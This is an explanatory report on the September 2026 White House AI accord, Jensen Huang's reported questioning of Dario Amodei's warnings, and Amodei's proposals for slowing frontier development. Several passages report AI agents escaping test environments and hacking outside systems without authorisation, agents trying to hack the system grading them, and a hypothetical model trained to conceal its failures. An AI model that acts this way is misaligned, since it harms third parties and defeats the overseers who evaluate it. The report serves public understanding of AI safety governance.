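# Jensen Huang's questioning of Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House, 29 September 2026

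## The White House lunch and the accord signed there

On Tuesday 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump held a lunch at the White House for the leaders of large American technology companies. That afternoon he and six of them signed a voluntary statement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that, around the time of the lunch, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and other executives asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms about AI's capabilities and risks. Because that conversation was private, the public accord is the firmest evidence of what the executives were prepared to agree on that day.

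Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993. The company designs most of the chips on which AI developers train and run their models, so its sales depend on what those developers spend on computing. Amodei left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, which he wants the leading developers to do together, with government help.

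Their disagreement involves a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. It gets a goal, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes continuing for hours. Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks an agent to repair a fault and it deletes the test that revealed the fault, the agent is badly aligned on that task, even if it is highly capable.

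An outside evaluator is an independent body that tests a company's models or checks its safety controls. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future. Basu reported from a leaked copy of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Why Trump called the executives in

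CNA's *Trump to host Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, other AI execs* (2026), a Reuters story from the morning of the lunch, attributed the rising pressure on the administration to reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems without being told to. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

The other worry was data centres, the large buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. Communities across the country had begun to oppose them over electricity demand and household bills. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, called the backlash a political challenge for Trump's Republican Party.

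The White House had already met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to try to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026) that he had been urging Trump for weeks to hold the September meeting.

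### The day in order

Trump began the day at the Mellon Auditorium in Washington, where he launched America.gov, a government website with an AI chatbot that helps people find and use federal services. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that Americans could soon use it to apply for a first passport without visiting an office. At the launch, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and promised that Washington would neither limit its development nor support calls for guardrails, according to *Read the deal*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026). He had therefore ruled out government limits on AI before the lunch, which left open what the companies would promise voluntarily.

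The lunch took place behind closed doors in the East Room. Trump later posted the seating chart, which placed Huang on his right and Elon Musk on his left. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat on Huang's other side. Amodei also attended, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD. Johnson and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, joined them.

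OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at the company's developer conference that day. While Altman was speaking, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers.

After the lunch, Trump, Johnson and the executives came out to the driveway by the West Wing, where presidents rarely speak to the press. Trump took questions for about half an hour while the chief executives stood shoulder to shoulder behind him. Johnson announced that the company leaders had just signed a document, which he described as a statement of principles containing voluntary commitments by the industry.

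Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the companies' "self-policing" to Associated Press reporters, but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The accord's text fits the first description much better, because each company checks itself with help from its own auditor and gains no right to inspect the others.

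Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to explain the contents. Amodei also spoke briefly, in a more cautious tone than the others. Johnson told reporters that there had been "great agreement in the room" and that everyone at the table accepted that safety and innovation could go together. Huang made a similar point that day, according to Basu: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

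These public accounts of harmony are compatible with the private questioning that the Journal's sources described. The list of controls did not commit its signatories to a view of how dangerous the technology is, so people with very different views on that could sign it.

On the driveway, Trump also said the executives had agreed to win over the neighbours of data centres by giving money to local schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. The accord's four layers do not include that promise and deal only with the safety of models. Reporters could not check this at the time because the White House had not released the document. When Axios asked for comment, it was told to switch on notifications for Trump's account on Truth Social, his social network, where he posted the text late that day.

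### Zuckerberg's draft and Huang's part in it

The accord began outside the government. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, pieced together the steps from Gold's Semafor story and another in Politico. Zuckerberg and Johnson sat next to each other at the dinner and talked. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang, and they discussed principles that the executives might bring to their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests.

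Politico, citing five people familiar with the meeting, described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the wording before the lunch.

All of these people are unnamed, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But two newsrooms reported the same account, and Zuckerberg said on the record that the executives had drafted the principles, so his leading role seems well supported. The evidence for Huang's role is weaker, at least on the wording, because that detail comes from two people whose interests outsiders cannot judge. Johnson said he had urged the meeting for weeks, which indicates that the dinner produced the document but that the plan to meet was older.

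If the reports are right, Huang came to the lunch promoting a safety document that included no slowdown, so his questions to Amodei were very unlikely to be an argument against safety controls as such. The two men must disagree about how large the danger is, how a chief executive should talk about it, or whether controls inside each company are enough.

Six companies signed the accord: Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. (xAI is part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and later White House statements list it as SpaceX.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Nadella and Bezos attended. This leaves a gap in the accord's coverage, because both companies develop their own AI models and rent out computing that other developers depend on.

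### The four layers

The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Its full title, as Johnson read it out, continues "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" (SI stands for super intelligence). The Indian news agency ANI reproduced most of the wording in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which puts quotation marks around the exact phrases.

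The signatories start from the premise that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The rest of the accord reflects that premise. It is a set of separate promises that each company could keep or break regardless of what the others do. Amodei's slowdown, by contrast, works only if the leading developers move together.

The first layer is a set of controls on the models. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and in use. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, fields in which a capable model might help someone do great damage. The document's most concrete demand is that the controls ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected this demand to incidents that Anthropic,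 Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months, in which a model had entered a computer system without permission.

Under the second layer, each company must give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems are fixed. Banks and other large firms have a similar arrangement, in which the people who run a safeguard are not the only ones who judge whether it works.

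Under the third layer, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. The auditor's task under the accord does not include judging whether the model is safe enough to release, so a company could pass the assessment with controls that work as designed but are too weak for the model.

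The fourth layer is a committee of the board of directors, independent of management. It oversees the people who operate the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any faults. Zuckerberg made this the main point of his explanation on the driveway, saying that the boards would independently review the auditors' findings. The signatories state that the four layers together will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the reports that might justify that confidence go no further than the directors.

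The companies also agreed to meet regularly and to update their safety standards and best practices as models grow more capable. They stated that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them.

Basu rightly found the reference to legislation vague. It commits no one to supporting a bill, and it has no date or trigger. But the six companies have called such controls critical to a safe future, so it will be somewhat harder for them to argue later that the controls would be unreasonable as law. For now, as Mascellino noted, the accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

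### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to test how well its newest model can hack. Its engineers build a small imitation network, hide a file on it and tell the model, working as an agent, to fetch the file. The network is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a mistake in the settings leaves a connection open. The model doesn't find the file there, so it follows the connection, guesses a password and enters a server belonging to an unrelated firm.

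The case is invented, but it is similar to four that Anthropic has reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other parties' systems without authorisation.

The first layer should have given the company a block on outgoing traffic and an alarm in case the block failed, as it has here. If the alarm works, engineers see a connection to an address outside the test and can end the run. Otherwise the model continues, and the company may not discover the intrusion until someone reads the logs.

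The internal team then has to find out why the block failed and make sure the fault is fixed. A good team would also search the records of earlier tests for the same open route, since a settings mistake rarely affects only one run.

The outside auditor judges whether the controls work as the company says they do. It might read the incident logs or try to get out of the test environment. The accord sets no interval between assessments, so the company and the auditor would decide the timing, and an auditor with a yearly contract could arrive many months after the incident. The board committee would receive the findings of the engineers, the internal team and the auditor, and would have to satisfy itself that the repair had been made.

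Even if a company did all of this, the owner of the server might still know nothing. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the owner, the government or the public, or to stop testing the model, suspend its training or postpone its release. The directors could order a halt, but they had that power before the accord. The accord also imposes no penalty on a company that neglects the controls altogether. Stan pointed out this gap and the lack of any timeline two days after the signing.

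A company could keep an intrusion quiet without breaking any of the promises of 29 September. Laws on computer intrusion and data breaches still apply whatever a company has signed, and some may require it to notify the victim. Companies also have their own reasons to disclose incidents, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did before the accord existed. Trump pointed to a commercial incentive, saying that the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong.

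### "Super intelligence"

The accord's title uses a term for AI that the federal government adopted the same day. Hours after the America.gov launch, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" or SI instead of "artificial intelligence" or AI in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason was that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, so "artificial" understates what they can do.

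*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a definition under which the new name, super intelligence, means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes, for example, a program that predicts how late a train will run.

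Among AI researchers and companies, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, has long meant a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in this sense when he warned this autumn that superintelligence was coming soon and that leaders must not hand society over to it. The accord that six companies signed at the White House uses the term in its title, but it is about the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, not machines far beyond human ability.

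Huang supported the name on its first official day by signing the accord that carries it, and, if Politico's two sources are right, he had helped prepare the text. In the dispute with Amodei, Huang and others reportedly objected to extreme language about what AI can do. Yet the document in front of them described existing products with a word that the field had reserved for its most extreme prospect. In the order, though, the word advertises promise, while in older writing it usually introduces a warning.

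Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, observed that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Trump called on Congress to write the new term into statute and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The 60 days ended on 28 November, but Giella was still quoting the borrowed definition on 6 December.

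Adoption has been patchy. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered his state's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached or are close to superintelligence in the older sense. Trump has called people who stick to the old term "the enemy", but some people in his own administration still use it. Giella found both names on a State Department page about the AI supply chain, and six of the twelve science projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their titles. In early December, Trump acknowledged that the technology "might be too super" at times and that some care was needed.

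### From the promised overseer to the December deadlines

Trump had said on the driveway that he would talk to the industry and congressional leaders and then, within days, name someone to oversee the accord. He had also mentioned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

On Sunday 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force also includes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay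 Clayton*, also listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The force seems to be what became of the committee of ten, but with a different job. Trump announced that it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and would protect the interests of all Americans. It would talk to consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. Overseeing the companies' safety promises was at most one part of its job. The six people named are all federal officials, and several run large departments or agencies.

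For two months the accord had no dates attached to it. During that time Avani Desai, who heads the security assessment firm Schellman, claimed in an opinion piece to have found a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do the work. Her concern is still real, because the accord asks for an independent and external auditor, but the company under examination picks that auditor.

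The task force met the six signatories on Thursday 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to a Semafor story cited in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must have its internal monitoring team in place and its external auditor hired by 31 December. The deadlines for standards on controls and for board reviews fall in January, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December.

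Under this schedule, the companies will choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. This won't necessarily cause harm if the audits wait for the standards, and auditors hired early might even improve them. For now, though, each company can hire based on its own idea of what the job involves. A company that misses any of the dates faces no penalty.

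## What unnamed participants said about the exchange

All public accounts of the exchange between Huang and Amodei derive from one Wall Street Journal report by Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey, who drew on people familiar with the matter. The accord, by contrast, has a published text and six signatures. Stan (2026) briefly summarised the report in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. The fullest retelling is in Chinese, in *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026) from ifeng, the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix Television. Because its wording has been translated, it is a better guide to what happened than to the phrases anyone used.

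### The question and the answer

About two dozen chief executives ate in the East Room, where Trump and Johnson got the large AI companies to agree to the accord's principles. After the meal, a smaller group of executives met White House aides and advisers in the Roosevelt Room, in the West Wing, to settle the text. Some of the Journal's sources said the exchange happened there. Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he publicly described the capabilities and risks of AI models in such extreme terms.

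According to Stan, Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. ifeng reported a slightly longer answer, that it was very important to tell the public truthfully what the models could do and not to play down the risks.

Amodei told reporters on the driveway afterwards that the country could win and stay safe if the whole industry and the government worked together, and Trump praised him. The Journal's reporters emphasized the contrast between this show of unity and the conversation just before it, but Amodei's public remark is consistent with his private answer, because one can believe both that the industry should describe the dangers bluntly and that it can manage them by cooperating.

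Huang's question is ambiguous. He may have meant that Amodei overrates the models and is therefore wrong about the danger, or that such language frightens voters and lawmakers and does harm even where it is accurate. Amodei's reported answer addresses the objection to his language, since if he believes the danger is large, he owes the public a plain statement of it. It does much less to address the objection about accuracy, because he could be honest and still be mistaken.

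The exchange, as the sources described it, is good evidence that Huang and Amodei disagree about how a chief executive should talk, but weak evidence about what Huang thinks the models can do. It provides no evidence about which of them is right.

### Zuckerberg's reply at the lunch

Some of the Journal's sources said that Amodei had raised concerns about AI safety in a separate conversation earlier, at the lunch. They said Zuckerberg replied that the best way to deal with those concerns was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice.

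The two conversations are easy to confuse, especially in short summaries. At the lunch, Amodei brought up safety himself and Zuckerberg offered a remedy. In the Roosevelt Room, other executives challenged Amodei about his earlier public statements. The sources named Huang as one of the questioners. They did not name Zuckerberg, although he had been as active as anyone in securing the accord.

Zuckerberg's reply is easier to believe than most private remarks because he said something similar in public within hours. Outside the White House, he told reporters that "this is a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", as Stan reported in an earlier article on his draft. His public statement is a little more modest, since "a start" implies that more may have to follow.

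His reply answered a safety concern by pointing to the principles, which in effect offered controls inside each company instead of the slower pace that Amodei wanted. The Journal described Zuckerberg and Huang as supporters of the White House's light approach to regulation. Both had argued against proposals from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to begin slowing model development, in coordination with the government, if that became necessary. The sources did not describe the concerns Amodei raised, so it is unknown whether he asked for a slowdown at the table.

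### Where the accounts differ

Stan wrote that Huang and the others questioned Amodei at the White House lunch. ifeng reported that the question came after the lunch and that the conversation took place in the Roosevelt Room. In *החיוכים בחוץ, המחלוקת בפנים*, the Israeli newspaper Maariv, drawing on news agency reports, gave the location only as a closed room.

"At the lunch" is most likely shorthand for the whole event. The ifeng version is longer and more specific, and it fits the layout of the White House. The East Room is in the main residence, while the Roosevelt Room is in the West Wing, a few steps from the driveway where the executives appeared next. However, only some of the sources placed the exchange in the Roosevelt Room. The others may have disagreed or not known.

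The timing is less certain. According to Stan, the exchange came just after the executives had agreed to sign, but according to ifeng, the group was still settling the principles. Both accounts can be true if the companies agreed in principle over lunch and then went to another room to finish the wording. That order also fits Johnson's statement on the driveway that the leaders had just signed.

The order of events matters because an argument over an unfinished text could be part of a negotiation. If Amodei had been holding out for stronger language, the others might have questioned him to get his signature, and Huang, who had been gathering support for the draft, would have had an obvious motive. Nothing in the reported accounts suggests this, and nobody described Amodei as asking for changes or threatening not to sign. In the order that best fits the accounts, he had already accepted the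 principles when his colleagues objected to his public statements, which the accord did not regulate.

The verbs also grew stronger as the story travelled. The link to the Journal's story contains "privately questioned". Stan's headline also has "questioned", but the one-line description of the same article has "pressed". In their headlines, ifeng wrote that the executives lobbied Amodei, and Maariv wrote that they demanded an explanation and he did not back down. An executive might question a colleague out of curiosity or irritation, but a demand implies that he expects the colleague to give way. The reported facts support the milder verbs, since no source is on record as saying that anyone asked Amodei to withdraw anything.

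### The dates

The exchange took place on Tuesday 29 September 2026. *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (Kinnard, 2026), published that day, lists Amodei among the guests at that Tuesday's lunch. *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) includes a news agency photograph of Amodei outside the West Wing with Trump and Zuckerberg, with the same date in the caption.

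Stan's article is dated 2 October, which is sometimes mistakenly given as the date of the exchange. The Journal had already published its story when ifeng posted a version at 8.49 a.m. on 1 October in Beijing, still Wednesday evening in Washington. Ramkumar and Dawsey had therefore found their sources and published within about a day and a half of the exchange, while memories were fresh.

Accounts also differ, less significantly, on the date of Amodei's separate meeting with Trump. Barmann put it one day before the lunch, implying Monday. The Journal's report, as relayed by ifeng, said the two men dined at the White House on Sunday 27 September, their first meeting in person. The Sunday date is probably right, since that account is more detailed. The other executives may have had this recent meeting in mind when they asked Amodei about his warnings, though no source said so.

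### What nobody has reported

The largest gap in the published accounts is what Huang himself said. The Journal's sources attributed a question to a group that included him, and no account separates his part from anyone else's. He may have raised the subject and pursued it, or only added a sentence to a colleague's question. The published accounts do not name the other questioners.

No sentence that Huang spoke to Amodei in private is publicly known, but his public remarks that week were reported in much more detail. Dave Lawler of Axios, whom Stan cited, noted that when Huang once said "AI" instead of "super intelligence" during a White House panel, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this."

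It is also unknown which warnings Huang had in mind. The Journal's reporters wrote that Amodei had warned of cyberattacks by AI models and of extreme unemployment, and that he had accused the White House and his competitors of playing down safety concerns. They offered this as background on why many people in Washington and Silicon Valley criticise him, but a reader could easily mistake it for the content of the conversation. Huang might have been thinking of jobs, hacking, human extinction or the accusation against competitors, some of whom would have been in the room. These are very different complaints, since an executive could accept that models break into computers and still find a forecast of mass unemployment absurd.

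The accounts don't say how long the conversation lasted, whether it was friendly or whether anyone took Amodei's side. No account places Brockman in the Roosevelt Room, though his reaction would have been especially interesting because OpenAI's leaders disagreed with Huang on some of the same points. Politico, as Stan relayed it, grouped Altman with Amodei as a supporter of heavier regulation and a slowdown, and described Huang and Zuckerberg as largely dismissive of people who see AI as an existential risk. No account places Trump in the room either, and the sources mentioned only his aides and advisers.

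ifeng's account includes no comment on the exchange, and no refusal to comment, from Nvidia, Anthropic or the White House. That shows little, since an outlet that condenses another's story often drops such lines. Stan stated that The Next Web had not independently verified the account, and no other newsroom appears to have confirmed it from sources of its own. Stan drew on Politico's reporting about the same lunch in the same article, but credited the exchange to the Journal alone.

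### How much weight the sources can bear

"People familiar with the matter" can mean an executive who sat at the table, an aide who stood by the wall or a colleague who heard the story in a car afterwards. Readers don't know which of these the reporters spoke to. The number of sources matters less than whether they learned of the event separately, because three employees who all heard about it from the same chief executive amount to one witness.

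Reports on the accord's origins gave more detail about their sources. Semafor relied on one source and had two others confirm the account, and Politico also gave the number of its sources. The relays of the Journal's report give no such count for the exchange, but they do show which details had less support. ifeng attributed the question to the Journal's sources generally, but Amodei's answer, the Roosevelt Room setting and Zuckerberg's reply each to "some" of them, who may not have been the same people each time.

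Testimony from unnamed participants is most reliable on simple facts that several people would remember alike: that the conversation happened, that Huang took part, and that the subject was Amodei's public warnings. A source who invented the scene would also have taken a risk, because everyone in the room could contradict it. The testimony is much less reliable on phrasing, tone and motive, which even honest witnesses recall differently within a day.

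The story also fits what the two men had been saying for months. This makes it more plausible, but it also means that someone who had heard only that Huang and Amodei had argued could have filled in the rest from their speeches.

Everyone who could have talked had something to gain. People close to Huang might want the public to see Amodei as isolated among his peers. They also had a reason to be discreet. According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few suppliers want a public quarrel with a large customer. People close to Amodei might want his answer known because it presents him as standing up for honesty in front of sceptical rivals. The filing for Anthropic's share sale showed massive expenses, as Barmann reported, so the company's leaders had good reason to care how investors saw him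 that week.

Accounts of the lunch show Zuckerberg offering a solution, which was his own draft. The Journal's reporters put his role in the context of Meta's wider effort to get on with Trump, who had attacked the company for suspending his accounts after the riot at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In Trump's second term, Meta settled his lawsuit over the suspension, ended its fact-checking programme, hired executives friendly to him and gave money to projects he supports. Zuckerberg had also been speaking often with Lutnick, whose department oversees a key government unit for testing AI. An aide at Meta or the White House would have had reason to present Zuckerberg as the peacemaker.

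The published version serves several of these interests, since Amodei's critics can point to the question and his admirers to the answer. The reporters may have heard from more than one camp, which would make the core of the story more reliable, but a single well-placed witness could have given the same balanced account. A detail is more credible when it hurts the person who supplied it, as it would if someone at Anthropic conceded that several executives had challenged Amodei at once. Readers cannot apply that test here because they do not know who supplied which detail.

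Ramkumar and Dawsey concluded from the episode that tension between Anthropic and the rest of the industry could obstruct the plan for companies to police themselves through model evaluations and internal controls. The exchange alone is weak evidence for that, since each company can set up its controls and hire its auditor whatever it thinks of Amodei's language. Conflict is more likely at the regular meetings where the signatories have promised to update their standards, because they will have to agree on how dangerous the models have become.

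## What Amodei had warned of in his own words

Amodei's latest warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came 17 days before the lunch and called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. The 3,800-word essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

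That employee was Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his resignation posts, in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon also wrote that many executives tone down their fears when speaking to the press. Huang and the others reportedly made the opposite complaint about Amodei, so that month Amodei was open to criticism from both sides over how the industry talks about danger.

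### His two reasons for slowing down

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He thinks refusing to build it would give up those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast would be reckless. The dangers he lists are losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Commercial competition can make all of them worse.

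For years Amodei said that a company could both compete at the frontier and invest heavily in safety. In his September essay he wrote that doing both was no longer enough, and gave two reasons.

One of Amodei's concerns was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. A model that writes better training code or runs experiments faster helps its developers produce a stronger successor, which then helps them even more. If each round is shorter than the last, people have less time to examine each new model before the next arrives. Amodei feared that the process could outpace our ability to understand and control the results.

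The other was an incident in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal. But he worried that in six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control, and a persistent one survives attempts to clean the machines.

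This is probably the most extreme forecast in the essay. Amodei gave it a date and a cost but no probability, and he called it a worry about what the agents could be capable of. At an Axios event in September 2025, he had put the chance of things going really badly with AI at 25%. But in a follow-up essay this November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. On that view, the 25% figure is at most an estimate of how well people will choose.

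### What the extra time is for

Amodei had not always favoured slowing down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

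Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believed that if a slowdown delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, and developers spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wanted the public to have more time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He made the same point on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where he said that slowing frontier research does not mean freezing the technology.

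In the November essay, Amodei called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it was verifiable and included China. Both statements came after the lunch, so the executives who questioned him had only the September version, in which he said less about stopping.

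### The first step: evaluators inside the company

Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and of the processes that produce them. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers.

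Parekh (2026) summarised the terms in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove passages only for security, legal reasons, commercial secrecy or other parties' confidentiality, and the evaluators may say publicly that a removal mattered.

The access matters because testing a finished model may not show why it behaves as it does. Suppose a company accidentally rewards a model during training for concealing its failed attempts. An evaluator who has only the finished model sees few reported failures and may conclude that it is reliable. An evaluator who can also read the training records has a good chance of finding the fault.

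The accord that Amodei signed on 29 September is much weaker on this point because the six companies did not promise their outside auditors access to training or a right to publish. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated "similar steps" across the industry, which overstates the similarity. By then Anthropic had begun working with its own embedded evaluators.

### The second step: slowing down together

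Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted voluntary industry standards alongside regulation that covered every American frontier developer, so that no company would lose business by being careful.

According to Parekh, Amodei prefers to use checkpoints. Developers would agree in advance that a model with a certain dangerous ability needs certain proofs of safety before its release. For example, if a model can break out of common sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software), its developer would need certification that the model's alignment meets a set standard before releasing it.

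The alternative is to limit what goes into a model, such as the computing power used to train it or the amount of AI labour a company uses for its own research. Amodei thought companies could game such limits more easily. For instance, a developer that finds a more efficient training method could stay under a cap on computing power and still build a much more capable model.

Any agreement of this kind raises a problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The typical offence is an agreement to raise prices or limit output. Any company may decide alone to release better models more slowly, but if four rivals agree to do so, their customers wait longer and no competitor is left to offer the improvement sooner. Amodei therefore wrote that the companies would need a narrow waiver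 for certain safety conversations and that it would help if the government mediated.

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that the companies made the agreement openly, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

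Four of the accord's six signatories were therefore defendants on the day of the lunch. Separate promises are probably much easier to defend in court than a shared speed limit, though no report has given this as the reason for the accord's form.

Not everyone accepts that a waiver is necessary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered its panel of contributors several positions on the question, including that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. That seems right for shared tests or warnings about incidents. It is less clear that existing law would allow an agreement on how fast to improve products, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow development.

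### The third step: China

Amodei was least confident about the last step, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Parekh reported four levels of ambition:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thought feasible;
- testing before release through a global standards body, which he thought hard to enforce;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the treaties of the 1970s that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, which he placed at the edge of the possible;
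- a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

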